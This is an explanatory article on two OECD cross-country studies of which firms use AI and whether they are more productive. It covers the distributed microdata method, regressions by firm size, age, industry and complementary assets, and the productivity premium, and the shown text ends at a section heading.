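# OECD cross-country studies of which firms use AI and whether they are more productive

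## How can the OECD compare firms across countries when the data are confidential?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries that collects statistics and advises governments on economic policy. Since 2023 its economists have published two comparisons of how firms in different member countries use artificial intelligence (AI). *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) covered 11 countries. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) covered 15 and added four other technologies. Firms answered the underlying surveys between 2017 and 2023, so the results mostly describe how businesses used AI before generative tools such as ChatGPT spread.

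Both teams wanted to know which kinds of firm use AI and whether those firms produce more per worker than others. They also wanted to know how much of any advantage is associated with AI itself and how much with the complementary assets that tend to accompany it, meaning whatever else a firm needs to profit from the technology. Calvino and colleagues sort these assets into human capital and technological capital. Human capital includes specialists in information and communication technology (ICT), ICT training for other staff and, in the few countries with suitable records, workers' education and occupations. Technological capital includes fast broadband and the use of other digital technologies, such as cloud computing.

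### Why published adoption rates are not enough

Figures on AI use are easy to find. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms in the member countries with data reported using AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The 2025 share was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones, but this gap is not necessarily an effect of size.

A published table can make firm size seem to affect AI use when the difference comes only from industry. In an invented economy with two industries, 60% of software firms and 10% of construction firms use AI, regardless of size. If 80% of large firms but only 15% of small ones are in software, the table will show AI use of 50% among large firms and 17.5% among small ones, which are nearly the real figures. Age and skills can mislead in the same way. A table of adoption rates also contains no data on output, so it cannot show whether AI users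 are more productive.

If a statistical office published finer tables, it would have to withhold many of the numbers, because a competitor could recognise the firms behind them. Dividing firms by four size classes, three age classes, sixty industries and whether they have ICT specialists already makes 1,440 cells. A survey with about 5,400 responses, roughly the size of the Belgian data, would have fewer than four firms in the average cell.

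Studying which firms use AI and whether they are more productive requires microdata, the records on individual firms from which statistical offices compute their totals. With microdata, an analyst can compare a large firm with a small one of the same age in the same industry. Statistical offices tightly restrict access to these records. For instance, researchers can use the French firm data only inside a secure environment, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office provides its records as strictly controlled research files. The OECD therefore could not simply gather fifteen countries' records on one computer.

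### Sending the program to the data

The OECD writes one program, and someone with lawful access runs it on each country's data. The OECD receives only the summary results, not the underlying records. This is called the distributed microdata approach. Economists pioneered it in the early 2000s in cross-country projects on firm demographics and productivity, according to the OECD's *MultiProd (v2.1)* (2025), a guide for countries taking part in a sister project.

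That project, MultiProd, studies productivity. A second, DynEmp, uses business registers to track how firms create and shed jobs. A third, MicroBeRD, studies business spending on research and development and the public money that supports it; its first results came from 20 countries. Calvino and Fontanelli could therefore copy a tested procedure when they began studying AI. They named their project AI diffuse, and the 2026 study extended it under the name Digital Diffuse.

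The OECD team writes the program, Digital Diffuse, in Stata, a commercial statistics package. For each firm, it needs only employment, turnover, industry, the year, and whether the firm uses each technology. If a country can also supply balance sheets or worker records, further modules use them.

National experts then run the program. In Belgium they work at the Federal Planning Bureau, in Italy at the national statistical office, and in Denmark at Aarhus University. The experts do not always work for an institution of the country whose data they analyze. Hélder Costa, one of the OECD's own authors, ran the French and Portuguese analyses, and Fontanelli, at the University of Brescia, ran the German one.

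The program cleans the records and adjusts money amounts for inflation and for differences in price levels between countries. It sorts firms into size and age classes and divides turnover by employment to get a rough measure of labour productivity. It also applies survey weights, which show how many firms each respondent represents. A typical survey includes every large firm but only a sample of small ones, so a small firm that answers may represent a dozen others. If a country has a business register but no ready-made weights, the program can calculate them.

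The studies produce three kinds of output. The simplest are shares, such as the percentage of firms in each industry or size class that use AI. Co-occurrence tables count the firms that use both technologies in a given pair, such as AI and cloud computing. Regressions estimate how an outcome differs between firms that are alike in other measured respects. The outcome is AI use in some regressions and labour productivity in others.

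Cells that could reveal a firm's data must be removed before the results leave the country. According to its guide, the MultiProd program blanks every cell with fewer firms than a minimum set by the expert, for example five. It can also blank a cell in which the largest one or two firms account for too much of the total, because a figure for six firms reveals a lot about one that makes nearly all the sales. The program saves an uncensored copy for the expert, who uses it to check the blanking against national rules and does not release it. Both AI studies have gaps due to confidentiality. For example, Calvino and Fontanelli's figures omit Korea's smallest size class and Switzerland's youngest age class.

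The remaining output goes to the OECD. Its staff check it for consistency and review the survey's definitions and coverage with the expert who ran the program before they compare the countries.

### One firm's record and what becomes of it

Suppose a Belgian maker of metal products fills in the survey. The left-hand columns below show its invented answers, and the last column shows what the program does with them.

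| Item | Answer | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| Persons engaged | 312 | Size class "250 or more" |
| Founded | 1994 | Age class "11 years or more" |
| Turnover | €84 million | About €269,000 per person, before price adjustments |
| Uses AI | Yes | 1 |
| Uses cloud computing, e-commerce and planning software | Yes | Three of the four other technologies in the questionnaire |
| Uses customer-management software | No | Technology intensity of 3/4, or 0.75 |

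Technology intensity is the share of the surveyed digital technologies, excluding the one under study, that a firm uses. It roughly measures how digital the firm already is.

The record then enters a regression together with all the others. In the simplest version, which Calvino and Fontanelli set out, the equation is:

AI = a + b₁ × size class + b₂ × age class + industry and year effects + e

AI is 1 for firms that use AI and 0 for firms that don't. The industry and year effects give each industry, and each survey year where there are several, its own starting level, so the equation compares firms in the same industry at the same time. The term e is the part of the outcome that the equation doesn't explain. The b terms are regression coefficients, each of which is the difference in the outcome associated with a characteristic when the other variables in the equation are equal. Because the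 outcome here is 0 or 1, each coefficient is a difference in probability.

Calvino and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.3748 for the largest Belgian firms, with a standard error of 0.0176 and a count of 5,375 records. This means that a Belgian firm with 250 or more persons was about 37 percentage points more likely to use AI than one with 10 to 19 persons in the same age class and industry. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between random samples of firms. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 34 to 41 points. Only the coefficient, the standard error and the count have to leave Belgium for this comparison. The metal firm's turnover, age and answer on AI stay there, and nobody could work them out from a coefficient estimated from 5,375 records.

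Researchers estimate the same equation separately in each country, an approach Calvino (2026) describes in *AI, human capital and productivity* as a harmonised methodology. No regression combines firms from different countries, so there is no pooled estimate. The closest substitute the study reports is that large firms are on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar small ones. This figure matches the unweighted mean of the fifteen national coefficients, which gives Ireland's 2,017 records as much weight as Korea's 38,629.

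Estimating the regressions separately for each country prevents a peculiarity of one country's survey from affecting the results for another. But when two countries' coefficients differ, we cannot tell from the regressions whether their firms differ or only their questionnaires.

### The surveys

The data come mostly from ICT surveys that statistical offices run among businesses. Eight of the countries follow the guidelines of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and Switzerland largely does. Germany and Japan ask about AI in innovation surveys, and the United Kingdom asks in a survey of management practices and business expectations. The table lists the sources of AI data that Calvino and colleagues used, with the number of records in the regression above.

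| Country | Survey | Years of AI data | Records | In the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2020, 2022 | 5,375 | Yes |
| Canada | Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use | 2023 | 3,895 | No |
| Denmark | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2016–2018, 2020 | 15,804 | Yes |
| Estonia | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2022–2023 | 5,808 | No |
| France | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2020, 2022 | 17,757 | Yes |
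| Germany | Mannheim Innovation Panel | 2018, 2020 | 6,159 | Yes |
| Ireland | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2023 | 2,017 | Yes |
| Israel | Survey on ICT Uses and Cyber Defence | 2020 | 1,987 | Yes |
| Italy | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2020, 2022 | 32,497 | Yes |
| Japan | National Innovation Survey | 2019, 2021 | 20,922 | Yes |
| Korea | Survey of Business Activities | 2017–2019 | 38,629 | Yes |
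| Netherlands | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2019–2021 | 30,295 | No |
| Portugal | ICT survey (Eurostat model) | 2020, 2022 | 8,465 | Yes |
| Switzerland | KOF Enterprise Panel | 2018–2020 | 4,248 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Management and Expectations Survey | 2023 | 11,762 | No |

The dates are not always exact. Eurostat asked about AI in its 2021 and 2023 survey rounds, but the study's annex dates these rounds 2020 and 2022 for Belgium, France, Italy and Portugal. The first study covers 11 countries, but its charts of AI use by firm size and industry leave out Ireland.

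The question on AI is nearly always yes or no, so a firm in which one clerk uses translation software gives the same answer as a firm that runs its warehouses with machine learning. Some surveys include a follow-up question, such as whether the firm developed its AI or bought it. Most surveys cover only firms with 10 or more people, and the program generally drops smaller firms from the rest.

Most of the data are also repeated cross-sections. Each round draws a new sample, although the Eurostat-model surveys include the largest firms every time. The surveys typically record whether a firm uses AI, but not when it started. The great majority of firms appear only once, so researchers can't compare them before and after they adopted AI.

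Calvino and colleagues studied big data analysis, robotics, 3D printing and the internet of things (devices that exchange data and take commands over the internet) as well as AI. This lets them check whether a pattern is specific to AI or common to advanced digital technologies. They also linked the surveys to firms' balance sheets in Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Portugal. The balance sheets provide value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays others for materials and services. Value added offers a check on turnover per person, a cruder measure of productivity.

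For Denmark, the Netherlands and Portugal, the program also used linked employer-employee data, which connect each firm to its workers' education, occupation and pay. The Portuguese records cover about 3 million workers a year. With these data, the program can measure, for example, the exact share of a firm's staff who have a degree, instead of relying on a yes-or-no answer about whether the firm has ICT specialists.

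### What limits the comparison

Running the same program in each country does not remove differences between the survey questions. Eurostat defines AI broadly, as "systems that use technologies such as text mining, computer vision, speech recognition" and several others to predict, recommend or decide. This includes chatbots, translation software and autonomous robots. Japan's survey asks only about machine learning, which it describes as a field of AI, and covers use at any time in a three-year period. Germany's one-line definition refers to computers that solve problems autonomously. The 2023 British question mentions chatbots that hold a conversation and answer complex questions, a description that fits ChatGPT, whereas the Korean answers date from 2017 to 2019, before any such product was on sale.

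The surveys also cover different types of firms. Korea's covers firms with at least 50 full-time employees and a minimum amount of capital, plus smaller firms in trade and other services if their turnover is above one billion won. The German survey covers manufacturing and business services, and the British one excludes farming and finance.

The German, Irish and Korean results on AI use are unweighted, so large firms influence them more than their number in the economy would justify. This badly distorts raw shares of firms using AI but has less effect on regressions that compare firms within size classes. The Canadian productivity regressions (though not those on AI use) are also unweighted, because many users of advanced technologies in Canada gave no turnover figure.

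Both studies report little about levels of AI adoption and instead compare groups within each country. Calvino and Fontanelli rank size classes within each country and count the countries in which a ranking holds. Calvino and colleagues set the highest industry adoption rate in each country to one and express the other industries' rates relative to it. They also advise caution in comparing countries.

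Comparing firms within each country removes much of the problem of differing survey questions, because every Japanese firm, for example, answered the same question. The differences still affect the size of the coefficients. If a narrower definition halves the number of yes answers in every size class, it also halves the percentage-point gap between large and small firms. A finding that the coefficient has the same sign across countries despite these differences is therefore much more reliable than a claim that the gap is twice as wide in one country as in another.

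## Which firms use AI, and what else do they have?

In all fifteen countries that Calvino and colleagues studied, large firms were more likely to use AI than small firms in the same industry. The estimates come from the previous section's equation, a linear probability model, which compares each size class with firms of 10 to 19 people and each age class with firms up to five years old.

A coefficient of 0.20 for large firms means that their rate of AI use is 20 percentage points higher than that of otherwise similar firms in the smallest size group, not 20% higher. If 5% of the smallest firms used AI, 25% of similar large firms would, which is five times the share. If 40% of the smallest firms used it, 60% of similar large firms would, which is one and a half times the share.

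### Size

The table lists the estimates in percentage points. A dagger marks estimates less than two standard errors from zero, which are too imprecise to distinguish from no gap. A dash means the regression had no data on age.

| Country | 20–49 people | 50–249 people | 250 or more | Over 10 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.8† | 9.8 | 37.5 | 1.8† |
| Netherlands | 6.7 | 15.9 | 35.1 | 0.1† |
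| Ireland | 3.7 | 8.6 | 32.9 | – |
| Portugal | 3.2 | 9.3 | 25.7 | −0.4† |
| Denmark | 3.0 | 7.4 | 23.4 | −4.1 |
| France | 1.4 | 6.8 | 22.4 | −0.3† |
| Estonia | 0.0† | 4.7 | 21.3 | – |
| Italy | 1.5 | 3.5 | 19.0 | – |
| Switzerland | 3.7 | 4.5 | 18.2 | −2.3† |
| Canada | 1.6† | 2.4† | 17.5 | 0.2† |
| Japan | 1.1† | 3.3 | 17.2 | 2.3† |
| Germany | 2.3 | 5.2 | 13.5 | – |
| Israel | 2.2† | 1.5† | 6.4 | −1.2† |
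| United Kingdom | 1.1† | 1.9† | 6.4 | – |
| Korea | 0.2† | 1.3 | 5.0 | −1.8 |

The average gap of 20 points applies only to firms in the largest size class. The unweighted average gap is 2 points for firms with 20 to 49 people and 6 points for those with 50 to 249. In Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom, the three smaller size classes do not clearly differ from one another.

Korea's 5 points are weak evidence that firm size matters less there. The Korean survey leaves out most small firms, so the reference group is an unusual set of trading and service firms.

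Size also predicts the use of other advanced technologies. Across the eleven countries with data, the same coefficient averages 26 points for big data analysis and 9 for 3D printing.

Calvino and Fontanelli mention fixed costs, scale advantages and access to data as possible reasons why large firms are more likely to use AI. A large firm can spread the cost of setting up a system over more sales, and it has more records to train the system on. The regressions cannot test these explanations.

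Part of the gap may also arise because the surveys record only whether anyone in the firm uses AI. Suppose every team of 15 people has an independent 2% chance of using it, whatever the firm's size. A firm with one such team then has a 2% chance of being counted as an AI user. A firm of 300 people has twenty teams, so its chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The gap is 31 points even though every team is equally likely to use AI.

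Together, size, age and industry explain less than a quarter of the variation in AI use among firms in each country, from 4% in Italy to 24% in Israel.

### Industry

The information and communication industry, which includes software companies, has the highest share of AI users in every country except Germany. There it comes second to professional and scientific services, which include consultancies, engineers and research firms. In the 2023 study, these two industries took the top two places in seven of ten countries. In the other three, second place went to accommodation and food (Switzerland), manufacturing and utilities (Israel), and administrative services and real estate (Portugal).

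Calvino and colleagues suggest that ICT firms use AI more partly because they employ many of the people who can build it. Some also sell AI, so a software company that tells a survey it uses AI may be thinking of its product. Manufacturing and utilities firms report using AI much less, although they lead in robot use in every country with data. They may use more AI than they report, because a manufacturer can run a machine with built-in AI without knowing it.

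The order was the same in 2025. According to the OECD, 57.3% of ICT firms and 36.8% of professional and scientific firms used AI that year. Use grew fastest where it had been rare, by 62.5% in accommodation and food and by 59.1% in construction. These are relative increases, so a rise of 5 percentage points, from 8% to 13%, would count as growth of 62.5%. ICT must have gained more than 11 percentage points in the same year, since AI use grew by at least 25.8% in every industry.

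### Age

Calvino and Fontanelli concluded in 2023 that older firms tend to be less likely to use AI than young firms of the same size and industry. Their estimates only partly support this. Firms older than ten years were less likely to use AI in Denmark, France and Korea, by 2 to 5 percentage points, but more likely in Belgium (by 4 points) and Japan (by 6). There was no clear difference in Israel, Portugal or Switzerland.

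In the 2026 study, the link between firm age and AI use is negative only in Denmark and Korea and unclear in the other eight countries with data on age. The French result disappeared when survey answers for 2020 and 2022 replaced those for 2018. In France and the Netherlands, firms aged six to ten were about 2 percentage points more likely to use AI than the youngest firms. The results for Denmark and Korea do not independently confirm the earlier ones, because both studies used the same survey years for these countries, and the Korean coefficients are identical.

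AI use thus had no general relationship with firm age in the years the OECD covers, but one may have emerged since. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms used AI, with higher rates among younger firms. *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes euro-area research in which young firms also led in AI use, especially those founded around or after late 2022, when advanced language models appeared. Such firms were too new to make up much of the sample in surveys that ended in 2023.

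### Skills and other technologies

To find out what else AI users have, Calvino and colleagues add the term b₃ × complementary assets to the equation. It stands for up to four variables, each with its own coefficient, though few surveys cover all four. Three are yes-or-no variables for ICT specialists, ICT training for other staff and broadband of at least 100 Mbit/s. The fourth, technology intensity, runs from 0 to 1.

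| Asset | Countries with data | Countries with a clear positive link | Size of the clear links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT specialists | 7 | 6 (all but Canada) | 5 to 13 points |
| ICT training for other staff | 6 | 3 (Estonia, Germany, Netherlands) | 3 to 11 points |
| Fast broadband | 4 | 1 (Estonia) | 4 points |
| Technology intensity | 10 | 10 | 13 to 90 points between using none and all of the other technologies |

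These counts come from the study's annex. In their executive summary, Calvino and colleagues count one country fewer for each: five of six for specialists, two of five for training and nine of nine for technology. Leaving out Estonia, for example, would produce those numbers. The annex counts are better to use because the annex reports the coefficients themselves.

Fast broadband may predict little because it has become so common. In most of the countries, more than 60% of firms have it.

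Technology intensity, the share of the survey's other technologies that a firm uses, is the most consistent predictor of AI use. The Dutch coefficient is 0.7546, which is the estimated gap in AI use between a firm that uses all of those technologies and a similar firm that uses none. Few real pairs of firms differ that much, so the expected gap is usually smaller. For example, if the questionnaire lists eight other technologies and one firm uses four of them while another uses two, their intensities are 0.50 and 0.25. If the firms match in size, age, industry, ICT staff, training and broadband, the expected gap in AI use is 0.25 × 0.7546, or about 19 percentage points.

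If the list had only four technologies, using one more would make the same difference of 0.25. The coefficients therefore depend on the length of the questionnaire, and Denmark's 0.90 does not show that digital firms have a greater lead there than in the Netherlands. The model also assumes that each step adds the same amount to the predicted probability. It can predict probabilities above 100%, so its predictions are least reliable for the most digital firms.

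Calvino and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that *prior* digitalisation matters for adopting AI. The surveys, however, record AI and the other technologies at the same time. A firm may have moved its data to the cloud years before it tried AI, or bought cloud services to run AI. A firm that trains a model on its customer records could also report that single project as both AI and big data analysis.

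It is equally unclear whether having technical staff leads firms to adopt AI or the reverse. In a forthcoming Danish study that Calvino and colleagues summarise, Frederic Warzynski of Aarhus University found that firms increased their share of technical workers both before and after they adopted AI.

These assets also account for part of the size gap. Calvino and Fontanelli estimated the equation with and without complementary assets in ten countries. Adding the assets reduced the coefficient for the largest firms in every country and lowered the unweighted average from 15 to 10 points. In France and Israel, the remaining gap was no longer clear. The comparison is rough because some countries had fewer usable records for the longer equation, but it suggests that large firms use AI more partly because they are already more digital.

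Large EU firms are still more likely than small ones to use enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which handles tasks such as accounts, stock and orders in one system. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* cites Eurostat figures showing that 89% of large firms used it in 2025, against 41% of small ones.

### Education and technical jobs

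Calvino and colleagues could also look at workers' education in the three countries with linked employer-employee data. For each additional percentage point in a firm's share of graduates, its likelihood of using AI was 0.53 percentage points higher in Denmark, 0.24 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Portugal. If two similar firms' graduate shares differ by 20 points, their likelihoods of using AI would be expected to differ by about 11, 5 and 3 points, respectively.

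These regressions leave out the survey answers on ICT specialists and training. Calvino and colleagues say the link with education remains when they control for technology intensity, so education is not just a proxy for a firm's use of other software.

The share of workers in technical occupations, such as engineers, technicians and software developers, predicts AI use less consistently. It was positively linked to AI use in Portugal but had no clear link in Denmark, perhaps because the category is too broad. Fontanelli and colleagues (2024) used narrower occupational categories in French data and found that firms with a larger share of ICT engineers were more likely to use AI, mainly because of ICT engineers who work in research and development. This held both for firms that bought AI from outside and for those that built their own. A larger share of engineers in other fields was also linked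 to building AI.

In British data, firms in which more than 80% of managers had a degree were 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, but the estimate is imprecise. Formal management qualifications made no clear difference.

### Which technologies go together

Calvino and colleagues also turn the co-occurrence tables into a network of technologies for each country and year. They then calculate each technology's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when a technology often appears alongside others that also score high:

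centrality of i = (1/λ) × sum over all j of (firms using both i and j × centrality of j)

Here λ is a constant that makes the scores consistent with one another. Cloud computing, ERP software, customer relationship management (CRM) software and fast broadband have the highest scores. AI is usually less central. In the Swiss network for 2019, cloud computing, ERP and CRM software form the core, while AI belongs to a separate cluster of advanced technologies.

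Calvino and colleagues call the central technologies enablers, but centrality alone is weak evidence for this because it depends on how many firms use each pair of technologies. Suppose that 50 firms use both cloud computing and ERP software, 10 use cloud computing and AI, and 8 use ERP software and AI. With the top score set to 1, cloud computing scores 1, ERP software 0.99 and AI 0.34. These scores mostly reflect how common each technology is. The regressions on technology intensity are stronger evidence of a connection because they compare AI users with similar firms that do not use AI.

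### Why websites and patents point to different firms

Other OECD researchers have identified AI firms without surveying them. Dernis and colleagues (2023) searched company websites in Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States for AI-related keywords. According to Calvino's summary, the companies they found were typically young, small ICT firms that had AI as their core business and provided solutions to customers.

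This does not contradict the surveys. A start-up that sells image recognition has good reason to mention AI on its website, but a bank that uses AI to detect fraud may not. A website search therefore finds mostly AI suppliers, while the official surveys find mostly AI users, which far outnumber suppliers.

According to Calvino and Fontanelli, an earlier study of the United Kingdom by Calvino and others (2022) combined patents and other intellectual property, online job adverts, websites and company accounts to identify different types of AI adopter. Patents and trademarks point to firms that develop AI or build it into their products, and job adverts point to firms that recruit people with AI skills. A shop that subscribes to a ready-made forecasting tool would not show up as an AI user in any of these sources, but it should report using AI in a survey.

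### Has the gap between large and small firms narrowed?

The gap in AI use between large and small firms has widened in percentage points, although the ratio of their rates of use has fallen. The 2023 and 2025 figures below are OECD averages cited in *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a briefing from the International Council for Small Business (ICSB). The 2024 figures come from *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (Calvino, Bianchini and colleagues, 2025).

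| Year | Small firms using AI | Large firms using AI | Gap in points | Large rate divided by small rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7% | 30.4% | 23 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | 11.9% | 40% | 28 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 17.5% | 52.1% | 35 | 3.0 |

The ratio of large firms' adoption rate to small firms' tends to fall as any technology spreads, because large firms' rate cannot exceed 100%. Comparing odds, the number of users for each non-user, partly allows for this limit. Large firms' odds of using AI were about six times those of small firms in 2023 and about five times in 2025, so small firms have caught up a little by this measure.

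All of these are raw shares, so they reflect differences in industry as well as size, and they define small firms as those with 10 to 49 people. They cannot be compared directly with the 20-point gap between similar firms in the regressions. The regressions end in 2023, so we do not know whether that gap has also widened.

In Europe, large firms are also much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that 41% of large EU firms used AI in 2024, compared with 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small ones. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026), a paper for the business association Eurochambres, Colajanni found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country considered between 2021 and 2025. In Ireland, 57.7% of large firms and 17.2% of small ones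 used AI in 2025, according to the country's statistics office, the CSO.

The first national results for 2026 show that the survey data behind the OECD studies are quickly becoming outdated. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Latvia, large firms are still much more likely to use AI than small ones, at 62.9% compared with 15.3% (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

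AI use is much more common in Finland. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share rose 17 percentage points in one year and was 83% among firms with at least 100 employees. Those larger firms can gain at most another 17 points, so if smaller Finnish firms keep adopting AI at close to the recent pace, the gap between the two groups will soon have to narrow in percentage points too.

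## Are firms that use AI more productive than similar firms?

In most countries in the two OECD studies, firms that used AI sold more per worker than similar firms that did not. Most of this advantage disappears when the comparison also accounts for how digital the firms are and their ICT skills.

Both studies estimate the advantage with a regression like the one for AI use. Labour productivity is now the outcome, and AI use moves to the other side of the equation:

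log(turnover per person) = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × size class + b₃ × age class + industry and year effects + e

In this baseline regression, the coefficient b₁ is the productivity premium, the gap in log productivity between AI users and non-users of the same size class, age class and industry.

### From logs to percentages

The outcome is a logarithm, so b₁ is only roughly a percentage difference. A difference between two logs is the log of a ratio, so an AI user's turnover per person is typically e^b₁ times that of a similar non-user. Calvino and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.3098 for Belgium and describe it as an advantage of 31%, but the exact figure is e^0.3098 − 1, or 36%. The approximation is close when coefficients are small. For example, France's 0.0768 is an advantage of 8.0% instead of 7.7%.

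The invented Belgian metal firm from the first section used AI and had a turnover of about €269,000 per person. If it were a typical AI user, a similar firm without AI would have a turnover of about €197,000 per person.

AI users were clearly more productive in 10 of the 14 countries with data in the 2026 study, which has no productivity regression for Ireland. The estimated premium was highest in Belgium and lowest in France. Calvino and Fontanelli had found a premium in six of nine countries in 2023, although the German one was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds. The Israeli, Korean and Swiss estimates are identical in both studies, so the later one adds no new evidence on those countries.

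Israel, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom show no clear productivity premium for AI users, but some of these countries' estimates are too imprecise to reveal one reliably. Israel's coefficient is 0.066 with a standard error of 0.219, which is compatible with AI users being anywhere from 30% less productive to 64% more productive than similar firms.

### Larger premiums in large firms

To see whether the premium depends on firm size, Calvino and Fontanelli included terms that multiply AI use by size class. The coefficient on AI use alone is then the premium among firms with 10 to 19 people. The premium among firms with 250 or more is that coefficient plus the coefficient on the term for the largest class.

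In Denmark, the estimated productivity premium for the smallest AI users is −0.044 log points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Large AI users have an additional premium of 0.232, which brings their total to 0.188, or about 21%. In Japan, the total for large AI users is 0.485, or 62%, even though Japanese AI users as a whole show no clear premium. The weighted regression gives small firms a lot of influence because they are far more numerous.

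The extra premium for the largest firms was clear in five of the nine countries (Denmark, Israel, Italy, Japan and Korea). In the 2026 study, large AI users were more productive than similar non-users in eight of the 12 countries with data.

Some of this may come from the size classes. The top class has no upper limit, so it groups a firm of 300 people with one of 30,000. If the biggest firms in the class are both more productive and more likely to use AI, AI users will show a premium that AI did not cause. These regressions also leave out complementary assets, which large firms are more likely to have.

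### Holding complementary assets equal

The extended regression adds b₄ × complementary assets, where the assets are the same variables that helped to predict AI use. The table gives the AI coefficient from both versions of the regression in the 2026 study. A dagger marks estimates less than two standard errors from zero.

| Country | Baseline | With assets equal | 95% range with assets equal | Records |
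|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.310 | 0.201 | 8% to 38% | 5,336 |
| Portugal | 0.197 | 0.074† | −3% to 20% | 8,440 |
| Canada | 0.182 | 0.057† | −8% to 22% | 3,425 |
| Korea | 0.176 | 0.016† | −5% to 9% | 38,608 |
| Estonia | 0.173 | 0.064† | −10% to 26% | 5,607, then 2,627 |
| Netherlands | 0.165 | 0.014† | −3% to 6% | 30,024, then 30,001 |
| Italy | 0.159 | 0.070 | 1% to 14% | 32,495 |
| Denmark | 0.115 | 0.024† | −6% to 12% | 15,598, then 4,001 |
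| Japan | 0.110† | −0.071† | −20% to 9% | 20,501 |
| Germany | 0.079 | 0.029† | −4% to 11% | 6,158, then 4,129 |
| France | 0.077 | 0.004† | −6% to 7% | 17,701 |
| United Kingdom | 0.066† | 0.023† | −15% to 24% | 11,734 |
| Israel | 0.066† | −0.034† | −38% to 50% | 2,019 |
| Switzerland | 0.038† | −0.025† | −11% to 7% | 3,934, then 3,535 |

The estimated productivity premium for AI users falls in every country when the firms compared are also equally digital, and it remains clear only in Belgium and Italy. A firm similar to the Belgian metal firm and equally digital, but without AI, would turn over about €220,000 per person, so the gap between the two is smaller but still large.

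Belgium and Italy are also among the countries with the fewest controls. Their regressions add only technology intensity, as do those for France, Japan, Korea, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Only the regressions for Canada, Estonia and the Netherlands include all four assets. The Belgian and Italian premiums might have shrunk further if the surveys had recorded ICT specialists and training alongside AI.

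The Dutch results are the most informative because they use a full set of controls and about 30,000 records. In the baseline, Dutch AI users have 18% higher productivity, measured as sales per person, than similar firms (e^0.1653 = 1.18). When the comparison holds assets equal, the coefficient drops to 0.0140, or 1.4%, with a standard error of 0.0238 and a 95% range of −0.033 to 0.061. The Dutch data therefore rule out a remaining premium close to 18%, but they are compatible with one of about 6%, which would still matter to a firm.

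Simple arithmetic links the two Dutch coefficients. When the same firms are in both regressions, the fall in the AI coefficient is

fall = sum over the assets of (asset's coefficient × gap in that asset between AI users and similar non-users)

The Dutch coefficients are 0.139 for ICT specialists, 0.120 for ICT training, 0.068 for fast broadband and 0.622 for technology intensity. The study does not publish the gaps between AI users and similar firms, so suppose that AI users are 25 percentage points more likely to have specialists, 25 points more likely to train other staff and 10 points more likely to have fast broadband, and that their technology intensity is 0.13 higher. Multiplying each coefficient by its gap gives 0.035, 0.030, 0.007 and 0.081. These add up to 0.153, close to the actual fall of 0.151.

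In this example, technology intensity accounts for just over half of the decline. Calvino and colleagues also find that it explains a substantial share of the decline in most cases.

### What a lost star shows

Calvino and colleagues report in their summary that the productivity premium remains statistically significant in only two of ten countries. An estimate can lose significance because it has moved towards zero, become less precise, or both, so this result does not show that AI made no difference in the other eight.

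Portugal is counted as losing the premium and Italy as keeping it, but Portugal's remaining coefficient is slightly larger (0.074 against 0.070). Italy has almost four times as many records, so its standard error is smaller. In the 2023 study, Italy's coefficient with assets equal was 0.075 and not significant. The 2026 study had twice as many Italian records and found a similar coefficient, 0.070, that was significant.

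Denmark's result changed in the other direction. In the 2023 version, its premium fell from 0.087 to 0.059 when Calvino and Fontanelli controlled for ICT specialists and training, but it stayed significant, with 11,597 records. The 2026 version also controls for technology intensity, and its extended regression has only 4,001 records, about a quarter of the baseline sample and the same number as in the 2020 survey round alone. The Danish comparison therefore compares a baseline for several years with an extended regression for what appears to be one year, and some of the fall in the premium from 0.115 to 0.024 may come from the change of sample. Estonia also loses more than half of its records, and the range around its extended estimate is wide enough to include the baseline estimate.

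The sample does not change in France, Italy and Portugal, and it changes by 23 records in the Netherlands, so the falls in these four countries come from the controls. To separate the effect of the controls from that of the smaller sample in Denmark and Estonia, the OECD would need to publish the baseline regression for the smaller sample.

Neither study combines its country results, but weighting each 2026 coefficient by its precision (one divided by the squared standard error) gives a rough average premium of 15% in the baseline and 3% with assets held equal (95% range roughly 1% to 5%). This average depends heavily on a few countries. The Netherlands carries a quarter of the weight, and without Belgium the 3% figure drops to 2% and is no longer clearly above zero. The average also treats surveys with different questions and controls as if they measured the same thing. Even so, "a small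 positive premium" describes the fourteen results better than "two countries out of ten".

### Confounder or channel?

Whether the smaller number is also the better one depends on why AI users have more of the other assets.

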